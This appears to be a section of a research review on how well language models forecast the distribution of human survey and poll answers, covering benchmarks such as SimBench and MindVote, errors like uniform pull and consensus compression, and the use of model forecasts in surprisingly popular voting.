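*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) puts 20 datasets into a common multiple-choice format. The datasets include opinion surveys from several continents, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries, personality tests and ratings of jokes. One set of 7,167 questions concerns the whole population of each dataset, and another set of 6,343 concerns groups defined by a trait such as age or religion. The researchers tested 45 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

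The SimBench score compares a forecast's error with the error of an equal split, *U*:

*S* = 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*)).

A perfect forecast scores 100, an equal split scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The compressed and flattened forecasts in the table both score 70.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the openly available DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5, and most models scored below 20. Nine models score below zero in the October 2025 version, and ten do in the later conference version by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026). The conference version also changes the formula to divide by the average error of an equal split over the whole dataset, because the original ratio is undefined if people split exactly evenly. The best score is the same in both versions.

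Scores depended heavily on the dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on American opinion surveys, but on ratings of jokes all five leading models did worse than predicting equal shares for every answer. On 114 factual questions that crowd workers had answered, the five models scored between 51 and 57. These questions come closest to the usual setting of surprisingly popular voting, because the model has to predict how many people will give each wrong answer.

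Part of the shortfall comes from sampling error in the human data. Each lottery question had only about 17 human responses, so the recorded shares are rough. A forecaster who knew that 60% of people would choose one lottery would still miss the recorded share by about 9 or 10 percentage points on average.

### What a score of 40.8 does not show

In both versions, Hu and colleagues interpret the best score to mean that the model's forecasts are closer to a uniform distribution than to the real one. That would be severe uniform pull. If pull were the only error, the score would be 100 × (1 − λ), where λ is the pull weight, so a score of 40.8 would correspond to a λ of about 0.59.

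The formula measures how far the forecast and the equal split each are from the real answers, not how far they are from each other. Suppose 70% of people choose one of two answers. An equal split misses that share by 20 points, so a forecast that scores 40.8 misses it by about 12. The forecast could be 58%, which is too flat, or 82%, which is too sharp. The 82% forecast is 32 points from the equal split but about 12 from the real share.

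The averages in the conference version of *SimBench* are consistent with both possibilities. The real answers are on average 0.348 from an equal split, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's forecasts are on average 0.191 from the real answers. The forecasts' average distance from an equal split must therefore be between 0.157 (the difference) and 0.539 (the sum). The score does not establish that the forecasts are closer to an equal split than to the real answers, because that would require a distance below 0.191, near the bottom of the range.

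Hu and colleagues also measured how well the models ranked the answers by popularity. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Neither consensus compression nor uniform pull changes the order of the answers, so other errors must lower the score too.

### How instruction tuning changes the forecasts

SimBench does contain evidence about direction, in its comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions. A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model follow requests, but Hu and colleagues use the term for all the later training that shapes a model's behaviour.

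Thirteen pairs of base and tuned models were compared on questions grouped by the normalised entropy of the human answers. Where people largely agreed, the tuned models scored up to 40 points higher than the base models. This advantage shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the tuned models did worse. The correlation between the entropy of the human answers and the benefit of tuning was −0.942.

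With two answers, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%, which is not unusually even. Tuning tended to hurt when the majority was smaller than that. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because it describes averages over groups of questions. A regression on individual forecasts showed the same opposite trends, but human entropy, the dataset and the model together explained only 17% of the variation in error.

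At the ends of the entropy scale, the distance between a forecast and the actual answer shares also shows the direction of the error. If people split exactly evenly, any forecast that misses must be too concentrated. If everyone agrees, it must either be too spread out or favour the wrong answer. The tuned models had larger errors than the base models on evenly divided questions, so they overstated agreement more.

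Some of the base models' advantage may come from flat forecasts that happen to suit divided questions. A model that always gave nearly equal shares would also do well on those questions, though badly where people agree, so the advantage does not show that base models understand disagreement better.

#### Two changes at once

Hu and colleagues also used different methods to get the forecasts they compared. They read the base models' forecasts from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. They had a good reason, because when they tried both methods on tuned models, stated percentages scored higher for every model, and token probabilities often scored far below zero.

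As a result, the 13 pairs do not isolate the effect of training. If the researchers had used token probabilities throughout, tuning would have looked much more harmful. The gain of up to 40 points on questions where people agree comes from tuning and stated percentages together. The comparison is still useful to someone choosing between a base model's probabilities and a tuned model's percentages.

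The same problem affects an analysis meant to explain the result. Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that works through an intermediate variable and a remainder. The intermediate variable was the entropy of the model's forecast. The calculation has three steps:

- Tuning lowered the forecast's normalised entropy by 0.11 on average.
- With tuning and human entropy held constant, the score rose by 15.6 points for each unit of forecast entropy. Multiplying the two figures gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points (the published coefficients are rounded).
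- The remaining, direct effect of tuning was +6.46 points, so the total was +4.72.

Hu and colleagues attribute the direct effect to better instruction-following, and the indirect effect to forecasts that are too concentrated. The positive link between forecast entropy and the score supports the second explanation: for equally divisive questions, more spread-out forecasts tended to be more accurate. But the switch from token probabilities to stated percentages could have contributed to both effects. Hu and colleagues also assume that nothing else influences both a forecast's entropy and its score. A model that doesn't understand a question might well concentrate its forecast on the wrong answer, which would make low entropy look more harmful than it is.

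#### The mode-seeking explanation

Hu and colleagues trace the loss of entropy to the goals of the two kinds of training. Both goals involve the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ), which depends on the order of its arguments. Pretraining minimises *D*(*p*‖*q*), where *p* is the distribution of text in the data and *q* is the model's distribution. The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data, so the model has to give some probability to everything that occurs there.

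Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of later training, rewards highly rated responses while penalising the model for drifting from its starting point. It minimises the divergence *D*(*q*‖σ), where *q* is the model's distribution and σ is a target distribution that favours highly rated responses. This divergence can stay small even when the model ignores part of the target. If σ gives three responses probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a model that always produces the most likely one has a divergence of ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. The reverse divergence, *D*(σ‖*q*), would be infinite. Hu and colleagues call this kind of training mode-seeking because it draws a model toward the peak, or mode, of the target.

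The theory doesn't explain concentration in a model that matches its target exactly, because both divergences are then zero and the choice between them makes no difference. In that case, the concentration has to come from the target itself, for example because human raters strongly prefer one kind of response.

The mode-seeking explanation also fits token probabilities better than stated percentages. It concerns how much a model's outputs vary, but a list of percentages is a single output. A model could write "40, 35, 25" every time, which is as mode-seeking as possible, and still describe a divided public. Mode-seeking training can explain why a model playing survey respondents keeps giving the same answer. To explain compressed percentages, it would need a further assumption, such as that the model bases its estimate of public opinion on its own answer.

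One comparison suggests the type of training matters. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained on records of people's choices in psychology experiments. On SimBench, the base model scored 1.2, Centaur 8.5 and the instruction-tuned version 16.6. Centaur's score rose as people disagreed more, while the instruction-tuned model's fell. However, Hu and colleagues list Centaur among the base models, so they presumably read its forecasts from token probabilities. This contrast too may therefore partly reflect how the forecasts were obtained.

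### MindVote and models trained on surveys

In *MindVote*, Mao, Tao and Wang tested whether any benefit from training a model directly on survey results carries over to its forecasts of social media polls. Their benchmark has 1,959 distinct polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, each paired with a machine translation, for a total of 3,918. Each poll had more than 100 votes and answers with a natural order, such as four levels of worry about losing a job to AI.

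Mao and colleagues' prompt described the platform's users and the topic's background, and asked the model to reason step by step before giving percentages. They report 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, so higher scores are better. An equal split scored 0.701, and repeated samples of the real votes scored 0.972, which is a practical ceiling. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 15 models, at 0.892, about 70% of the way from the equal split to that ceiling.

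Three of the models had extra training on American survey data. All three scored higher than an equal split but lower than the general-purpose versions of the same models.

| Model | Score, general-purpose | Score, survey-tuned | Most popular answer right, general-purpose | Most popular answer right, survey-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.844 | 0.805 | 46.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.807 | 0.774 | 36.9% | 37.8% |
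| Mistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.782 | 36.5% | 37.0% |

Mao and colleagues call this a specialisation pitfall and attribute it to the survey data, which lacks the context of a social media post. Their comparison cannot establish that cause, because the survey-tuned models started from base models, whereas the general-purpose versions had been through instruction tuning. The prompt required step-by-step reasoning and a structured reply, which instruction tuning helps with and survey training doesn't. The survey-tuned models may have had no less knowledge of online opinion than the others but handled the request badly. Two of the three were slightly better at naming the most popular answer, which is hard to explain if they had generally lost knowledge about opinion.

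The researchers also removed the background information from the prompts. The survey-tuned models' scores fell by 7.0% to 7.5%, compared with 5.2% to 6.6% for the general-purpose versions of the same models. The survey-tuned model lost more in all three pairs, but only by one or two percentage points. In their preprint, Mao, Tao and Wang (2025) describe the survey-tuned models' losses as dramatically larger.

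MindVote does show how often models pick the wrong winner. Even o3 named the most popular answer in only 58% of the polls, compared with about 31% for random guessing. As the earlier calculations showed, neither flattening nor sharpening can correct a two-answer forecast that puts the wrong answer first.

Mao and colleagues used a language model to sort Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worst forecasts by type of error, and 42.5% involved wrong assumptions about the platform. For example, the model predicted that Reddit users would think a paid subscription to a TikTok influencer was worth the money, but the voters were mostly negative. For a poll on whether people say "X" or "Twitter", it relied on the date of the official name change and underestimated how long users would keep the old name. A distance score does not separate such errors from forecasts that are only too flat or too sharp.

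### Models released in 2026

The models tested in SimBench and MindVote are now old. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer ones on 961 survey questions, 940 of which come from SimBench's survey datasets. In its measure of accuracy, a forecast is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of *r* randomly chosen people.

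On these questions, guessing an equal split is as accurate as polling 4.4 respondents. The openly available models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, are as accurate as polls of 6 to 8 respondents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matches a poll of 20.7, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the sixteen models, matches a poll of 23.2. On a question where opinion divides 60% to 40%, a poll of 23 people would typically be off by about 10 points, which is nearly as large as the 12-point surprise gap in the Philadelphia example.

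These figures cannot be converted into SimBench scores, because they are based on squared errors, which give large misses more weight, and cover only part of the benchmark. As a rough guide, taking square roots puts Claude Fable 5.2's typical error at about 44% of the error from predicting an equal share for every answer.

Older survey results may have been in the models' training data, so Bang and colleagues added 250 questions from polls that began between October 1 and November 6, 2026, after the models' training. Claude Fable 5.2 is worth 49 respondents on these questions, and an equal split is worth 5.4. Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better, so the figure of 49 does not mean that new polls are easier in general. On surveys from Africa and Latin America, the same model is worth only 17 respondents.

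One check in the study bears on consensus compression and uniform pull. If a model's percentages were consistently too sharp or too flat, raising them all to a suitable power and rescaling them would make them more accurate. Bang and colleagues estimated such a power from six survey programmes and applied it to a seventh, together with an adjustment for answers such as "don't know". The GPT and Claude models' scores changed little. The weakest model's score rose from 9.6 respondents to 10.2, and Claude Fable 5.2's fell from 23.2 to 21.7. Their percentages therefore had no large, consistent error in either direction. A model could still be too sharp on some questions and too flat on others, which a single power would not correct.

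By contrast, the raw token probabilities of three small open models were far too concentrated. They were worth between 1.3 and 3.9 respondents, less than an equal split was. Rescaling the probabilities raised that value to between 6 and 7 respondents.

Newer models still understate diversity when they predict individual people's responses. *BehaviorBench* pooled such predictions from 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for personality surveys and economic games. General-purpose models predicted the average response more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but the specialised models better preserved the spread of responses. In MindVote, by contrast, specialised training made forecasts less accurate, but those models faced unfamiliar material and had to state percentages.

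The remaining errors in stated percentages are concentrated in a few questions and shared by many models. The worst tenth of the questions accounts for half of Claude Fable 5.2's squared error. When that model misses a share by more than five points, GPT-6 Astra misses in the same direction 93% of the time. Averaging models therefore helps only a little. Bang and colleagues found that the best weighted combination of all sixteen models was worth 24.8 respondents, versus 23.2 for the best single model.

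## How the method of asking changes the direction of the error

Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for 20 groups of American adults and found that the direction of the error depended on how the model was asked. When it wrote out percentages, they were slightly more spread out than people's real answers, but when it played one respondent at a time, the simulated respondents agreed with each other far too much. These errors favour different answers in surprisingly popular (SP) voting, so the choice of method can decide which answer wins.

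### One model asked in two ways

Each group combined one of five political ideologies, one of two genders and one of two racial categories. With 84 policy questions, this gave 1,680 sets of answer shares to predict. To simulate respondents, the researchers asked the model to represent a randomly selected member of a group, justify an opinion in one sentence and choose an answer. They repeated each request 20 times and counted the answers. To get the stated shares, they asked the model once for the percentage of the group that would choose each answer.

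The stated shares were closer to the survey in 77% of comparisons. Gong and colleagues measured spread by numbering the answers in order and taking the standard deviation. On average, the standard deviation was 0.042 higher than that of the human answers for stated shares and 0.423 lower for simulated respondents. The unit appears to be one step on the answer scale, because the paper's largest error, 0.591, would be impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

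On a yes-or-no question where 80% of people say yes, an excess of 0.042 would correspond to a forecast of about 73%, or a pull weight (λ) of about 0.22. The error for simulated respondents was ten times as large. It came mainly from cases where all 20 answers were identical, and chance can explain few of those. If 80% of a group held a view, 20 random members would all hold it only about 1% of the time. The prompt specified a random member of the group, but the model kept giving the most probable answer.

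The average error for stated shares is small partly because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. Across all the prompts the researchers tried, the average excess was 0.046, with a standard deviation of 0.124. If the errors were normally distributed, about a third of the forecasts would have been too concentrated.

Standard deviation is also an imperfect measure of uniform pull. On a five-point scale, equal shares for all five answers give a standard deviation of 1.41, while a population divided evenly between the two extremes has one of 2. Pulling the divided population's distribution toward equal shares would therefore lower its standard deviation, so excess spread is a reliable sign of uniform pull only when there are two answers.

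### Where people nearly agree

When a group was almost unanimous, stated shares were sometimes less accurate than simulated respondents because they included too much disagreement. The simulated respondents all gave the same answer, which was closer to the truth.

The formula for uniform pull suggests why. The pull moves each share toward an equal split by λ times its distance from that split, so it changes lopsided shares the most. With two answers and λ = 0.2, a share of 60% falls by 2 points and a share of 97% by 9. Forecasts also can't exceed 100%, so a forecast for a 97% majority can be at most 3 points too high but much further too low. Even errors with no systematic direction would therefore tend to understate agreement.

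Gong and colleagues reminded the model that the distribution need not be symmetrical or bell-shaped and that some answers might get no support, but this had no significant effect on spread. Asking for a short justification reduced the excess by 0.013, which was small but statistically significant.

In SP voting, a more accurate forecast can do more harm than a less accurate one. Suppose 97% of voters answer a factual question correctly. Simulating respondents gives a forecast of 100%, while asking the model to state the share gives 88%. The simulated forecast is off by 3 points, but it makes the wrong answer surprisingly popular, because that answer's 3% of the vote exceeds the predicted zero. The stated forecast is off by 9 points, but the correct answer still wins because 97% exceeds the predicted 88%.

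### Predicting the error from the question

The spread error in stated shares was partly predictable from the question and the group. Gong and colleagues turned the text of each question into an embedding, a list of 100 numbers representing its meaning. They predicted the error from this embedding, the group's characteristics, the number of possible answers and the type of prompt. They used Bayesian ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small to limit overfitting, and fitted it on some questions and tested it on others.

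When the regression let the effect of a question's topic depend on the group, it explained about 69% of the variation in the spread error on the test questions (R² = 0.687). Without this interaction, R² fell to 0.378, so the error depended heavily on the combination of group and topic. Ideology also mattered by itself, with the excess spread greatest for liberal groups and smallest for very conservative ones.

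The regression was much worse at predicting how far the model would misjudge a group's average opinion, with a test R² of 0.268. It was therefore more reliable for identifying forecasts likely to be too flat than for identifying those likely to get the average wrong. For simulated respondents, the regressions predicted errors on new questions less accurately than a simple average would have.

The figure of 0.687 may be unreliable because the embedding represents each question with more numbers than there are questions in the study, and the test set can contain only some of the 84 questions. The regression for overall accuracy also did better on the test questions (0.526) than on those used to fit it (0.474), which suggests that the results depend on how the questions were divided.

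A larger limitation is that all of this evidence comes from one small, old model. Its training data ran to October 2023, months after the survey results appeared, so it may include summaries of them. Newer models may not flatten shares in the same way. When Bang and colleagues used a single sharpening exponent to correct the shares stated by 2026 GPT and Claude models, accuracy changed little.

### Agreement within groups and across a population

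The July 2026 benchmark *When Synthetic Users Fail* compared the two methods in four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Meta's Llama models. Each prompt described one person and asked either for that person's answer or for the probability of each possible answer. The researchers then pooled the results. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which they analysed for 63 countries.

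The models' probabilities matched the American answers better than their single answers did, and the difference was larger on the World Values Survey. The Jensen–Shannon divergence there was 0.037 to 0.046 for probabilities and 0.274 to 0.382 for single answers from the same three models. The comparison excludes Llama 3.1 8B because 85% of its replies to the request for probabilities were unusable.

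These divergences don't show the direction of the error, but the researchers also calculated how much of the variation in answers could be explained by a person's group, which gives some indication of it. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks and up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% and 60% to 69%. Asking for probabilities did not reliably reduce this exaggeration, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the American survey it was slightly greater.

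*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reported a similar combination of errors. Simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal.

Both errors can occur at once, and their effect on a forecast depends on which people are counted together. Each of the invented examples below has two groups of equal size.

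| Real "yes" share in each group | Simulated share in each group | Real overall share | Simulated overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 100% and 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 60% and 40% | 100% and 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% and 60% | 100% and 0% | 75% | 50% |

GPT-4o-mini's simulated respondents were too uniform *within* narrowly defined groups, but a mixed population of simulated people will not necessarily be too uniform. Even when every simulated group is unanimous, the overall forecast can be too sharp, exactly right or too flat.

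In the November 2026 vaccine study, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, three models predicted the answers of 340 Americans from six characteristics, including age, education and party. The researchers divided the variance of each model's predictions by the variance of the real answers, so a ratio below 1 means the simulated population was too uniform.

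| Model | Vaccines are safe | Confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's excess variance on vaccine safety resembles the last of the invented examples. The model's predictions leaned toward distrust of vaccines and missed Republicans' answers by an average of 1.62 steps on a five-point scale, compared with 0.60 for Democrats. It seems to have exaggerated Republican distrust. Gemini 3 Flash's ratio was close to 1, but its predicted shares were wrong. The model put 63% of people in a single category and 1% in the neutral one, which 26% had chosen.

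A forecaster who has to give one best guess per person inevitably loses some variety. If 70% of people with the same profile agree with a statement, "agree" is the best guess for each of them, and a count of the guesses shows 100% agreement. In the vaccine study, an ordinary statistical model using the same six characteristics had variance ratios of 0.71 and 0.83. GPT-5.4-mini lost much more variety than that model did. The researchers had taken the most common of its ten predictions for each person, but using a single random prediction instead gave almost the same ratio.

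If these predictions served as forecasts in an SP vote, the choice of model could reverse the result. Among people who were not neutral about vaccine safety, about 95% agreed that vaccines are safe. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions imply 100% agreement, which would make "disagree" surprisingly popular, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions imply about 64%, which would make "agree" surprisingly popular. If the neutral answer were included, "neutral" would have the largest surprise gap for both models, because they almost never predicted it.

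### Stated shares and token probabilities

In recent instruction-tuned models, token probabilities are usually much more concentrated than stated shares. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two across six models and three sets of questions on political, international and literary opinion. The prompts asked the models to simulate a particular group, either by choosing an answer or by writing out percentages. Average normalised entropy was 0.75 for the human answers, 0.85 for stated shares and 0.32 for token probabilities.

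On a two-answer question, these entropies correspond to a leading share of about 79% for people, 72% for stated shares and 94% for token probabilities. The stated shares are therefore pulled toward uniform with λ of about 0.22, and the token probabilities are compressed with a sharpening exponent (γ) of about 2.1. If an unbiased forecaster predicted 75% for the majority answer, a pull of this size would change the winner only when the actual vote was between about 70% and 75%, while the compression would change it when the vote was between 75% and about 91%. Compression would therefore cause more wrong selections unless the vote on most questions fell in the narrower range.

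The two methods also often differ on which answer is most popular. On World Values Survey questions, their top answers differed 37% of the time, on average, across three models. Neither method was clearly better at identifying the answer people gave most often. Both averaged about 0.79 out of 1 on a measure that gives partial credit for choosing a nearby answer.

When the methods' leading answers differ, at least one method has produced the wrong majority answer, an error that neither λ nor γ describes. The 37% figure may overstate how often this would happen on questions with two options, because many World Values Survey questions have more options and therefore more ways for the leading answers to differ.

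Liu and colleagues also mixed the two forecasts, choosing the weights so that the result stayed close to the stated shares but usually kept the leading answer from the token probabilities. The mixture's average entropy was 0.73, almost the same as the human figure. Even so, the mixture was farther from the human answers than the stated shares alone, with a total variation distance of 0.338 compared with 0.288.

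#### Sampling temperature

Token probabilities help explain why simulated respondents are so uniform. When a model answers without writing any reasoning first, it draws its answer from these probabilities. The sampling temperature *T*, which controls how random the output is, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* before rescaling. A temperature below 1 therefore sharpens the model's own probabilities with γ = 1/*T*. At the vaccine study's temperature of 0.2, γ is 5, which would turn probabilities of 60% and 40% into 88% and 12%.

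A temperature of 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so it does not help if they are already too concentrated on a few answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked a model for travel destinations from a set of 300 airports. Repeated requests for a single destination produced almost no variety at temperatures of 0.2 and 1. When the model wrote out a distribution instead, it included 34 or 35 destinations. These counts measure variety rather than accuracy, but they show that simulated respondents can give nearly identical answers even at a temperature of 1.

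#### Training can reverse the ranking

In *BehaviorBench*, general-purpose models were usually more accurate when they stated the shares directly, but models trained on records of human behaviour tended to do better when researchers counted up their simulated answers. One of the latter, Centaur-70B, ranked second when its answers were counted and last when it stated the shares. This may be because training a model to reproduce individual choices does little to train it to describe a population.

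### The order of the options

Earlier research reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about token probabilities. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, on subjects such as employment and health insurance. After correcting for the order of the options, they found that the models' answers were spread too evenly across the options.

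The correction was necessary because the models, especially the small ones, favoured whichever option was labelled "A". The researchers asked each question with its options in many orders, using every possible order where practical, and averaged the probabilities for each answer. After this adjustment, the models that had not been instruction-tuned had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question, meaning that they gave the answers nearly equal probabilities. They did so even when asked whether a person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

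Averaging over both answer orders can turn two very sharp forecasts into a flat one. Suppose a model always gives 90% to option A. If A is "yes", the forecast is 90% yes, and if A is "no", it is 10% yes, so the average is 50%. A model that gave "yes" 90% when it was listed first and 30% when it was listed second would average 60%, which would reflect some preference for the answer itself.

Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their adjusted answers were still flatter overall than the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the real shares than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

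These results are compatible with the very sharp probabilities in *Speak vs. Know*. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over option orders, while Liu and colleagues apparently used a single order. The earlier prompts put the survey question directly to the model, without asking it to represent a group. Many of the earlier models also had no instruction tuning, and *SimBench* associates instruction tuning with more concentrated forecasts. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much each difference contributes, but the treatment of option order probably affects the direction of the error when token probabilities are used as forecasts.

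Option order still affects newer models. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from ten open models, using political surveys from the United States and Germany. They reversed the options and switched between full-text and lettered answers, then used Fleiss's kappa to measure how consistently a model preferred the same answer for the same person. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

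For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, the most stable method was having the model choose an answer in a fixed format, with a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for stated distributions and 0.27 for ordinary token probabilities. In the smallest models, kappa for stated distributions was only 0.07. Ahnert and colleagues found that choosing a single answer was generally best for predicting individuals, but stated distributions consistently came closest to the answer shares of whole groups, which are what a vote forecast has to predict.

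#### When flat forecasts look accurate

Flat forecasts' advantage on evenly divided questions can also distort comparisons between groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared to represent some demographic groups better than others mainly because those groups' answers were more evenly split across the options.

The same problem appears with stated shares in *Speak vs. Know*. Out of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-best match for the shares stated by OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model trained on almost no Mongolian text. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.888 for Mongolia and 0.892 for the United States. An equal split would have scored 0.863 for Mongolia and 0.800 for the United States, so the model improved on an uninformed guess much more for the United States.

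### Simulated groups that discuss the question

Simulated people can also become too uniform by talking to each other. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each AI agent started with the answer one human participant had given before the discussion. All agents used the same DeepSeek model, in either its chat or its reasoning mode.

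In the 45 groups where every human participant had spoken, humans reached full agreement 51.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for agents in chat mode and 95.6% for agents in reasoning mode. However, when Shao replaced the familiar cards with an equivalent set of unfamiliar ones, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

The discussion caused much of the agreement in chat mode but little of it in reasoning mode. In a separate control with the original cards, hiding the other agents' messages lowered full agreement from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. Shao also reports that the agents agreed too little on a subjective task, so the result may not extend to opinion surveys.

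This is evidence about simulated votes, since no agent predicted the others' answers. Using the agents' final answers to forecast human votes would overstate consensus. If those answers were themselves the votes, SP voting would often have no minority answer left to select.

### Which answer each method would favour

The table gives the usual direction of error for each method. The last column is inferred from the formulas for uniform pull and consensus compression, because these studies did not run SP votes. The inference assumes two possible answers and a forecast that correctly identifies the majority. If the forecast puts the minority ahead, SP voting selects the majority regardless of the method used.

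| Method | Usual direction of error | Answer that SP voting would favour (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated shares | Slightly too flat in several studies; no large, consistent error in the newest GPT and Claude models | Majority answer where the shares are too flat |
| Simulated respondents from one narrow group | Much too concentrated | Minority answer |
| Simulated respondents from a mixed population | Often too concentrated, but too spread out for some models and questions | Minority answer if too concentrated, majority answer if too flat |
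| Token probabilities from one option order | Much too concentrated in recent instruction-tuned models | Minority answer |
| Token probabilities averaged over option orders | Too flat in models tested up to 2024 | Majority answer |

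## Surprisingly popular voting among language models

In the experiments published so far, surprisingly popular (SP) voting among language models has been no more accurate overall than majority voting. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who ran the most detailed experiment, attribute this to mistakes that the models share. A simpler cause, also suggested by their figures, is that a model asked the same question many times nearly always gives the same answer, which leaves the forecasts little chance to change the result.

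### How the experiment worked

The researchers used five open models released in 2025: Google's Gemma-3-4B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Every question had two possible answers. Thirty-five were yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and the rest came from three other benchmarks, with 100 questions each:

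- BoolQ has factual questions that people typed into a search engine.
- Com2Sense has short scenarios that either make sense or don't.
- Predict-the-Future has questions about events after the models' training.

Each model answered each question 25 times at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0, except that Gemma-3-4B has no Com2Sense results. The researchers used separate prompts, repeated just as often, to ask what percentage of language models would answer yes and what percentage would answer no.

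A model's votes and forecasts therefore came from different conversations. In the human studies, each person gave both, so someone who knew the capital was Harrisburg could also foresee that most people would get the question wrong. Here, the reasoning that led one sample to vote against the others could not inform a forecast.

### Results for each model

The table gives the accuracy of both rules at a temperature of 1.0, when each model votes only with its own samples.

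| Model | Exam, majority | Exam, SP | BoolQ, majority | BoolQ, SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 28.7% | 28.7% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.7% | 11.2% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.7% | 8.4% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.2% | 25.4% | 69.9% | 72.1% |

These percentages are probably averages over random resamples of the questions, because no whole number of correct answers out of 35 gives 28.7%. When rounded to whole questions, the two rules' exam scores are the same for three models. SP voting gets one fewer question right for Qwen3-32B and two more for Qwen3-235B. On BoolQ, the two rules' scores never differ by more than two questions in 100.

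Differences this small are well within the margin of error. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 9 points on either side of a typical BoolQ score and up to 17 points on the exam.

On Predict-the-Future, both rules scored between 45% and 54%, close to guessing. The largest difference was for GPT-OSS-120B, where SP voting scored 50.4% and majority voting 45.4%.

### Nearly unanimous votes

If a model's samples are nearly unanimous, almost any forecast makes the majority answer surprisingly popular. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 49 of 50 samples, or 98%, and forecasts 90% for "yes." The actual share is 8 points above the forecast, so "yes" wins, as it would in a majority vote. "No" could win only if the forecast for "yes" were above 98%.

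The same forecast could overstate agreement among people. If 75% of people would answer "yes", consensus compression with a sharpening exponent of 2 would produce a forecast of 90%. But compared with the model's own votes, 90% is too close to 50%, with a pull weight of 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. Forecasts that exaggerate human agreement can therefore still lead surprisingly popular voting to favour the majority answer when the voters are copies of one model.

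The wording of the prompt makes relative flatness more likely. The researchers asked about language models in general, but all the votes in these results come from a single model. If 80% of language models would answer "yes", then 80% is the correct forecast, even though it is 18 points below this model's vote.

This explanation is inferred from the accuracy figures, because the paper gives no vote shares for individual questions. It names two measures of agreement, vote entropy and Fleiss's kappa, but reports no values for either. If every vote were unanimous, a randomly chosen sample would be right as often as the majority. On BoolQ, the two accuracies are within 0.1 points of each other for Gemma-3-4B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, which is consistent with nearly unanimous votes.

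A simple model turns this comparison into an estimate. Suppose the majority is right on a fraction *a* of the questions and has an average vote share of *u*, whether it is right or wrong. A single sample is then right with probability

*s* = *au* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *u*).

For GPT-OSS-20B on BoolQ, *s* is 74.0% and *a* is 79.9%, so the estimated average majority is about 90%. The estimate is about 96% for Qwen3-32B and almost 100% for the other three models. These estimates assume that right and wrong majorities are equally large. Gemma-3-4B would have the same two accuracies if its majorities averaged 90% when they were right and 84% when they were wrong.

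The majority answer also differed between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 in only 2.9% of cases, so few votes can have been close to even. This is limited evidence of near-unanimity, because even two sets of 25 samples from a 70–30 split would have different majorities only about 3% of the time.

Research on other tasks suggests the same. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models' answers with and without written reasoning on five benchmarks. With reasoning, the models were wrong less often, but their remaining wrong answers were more alike.

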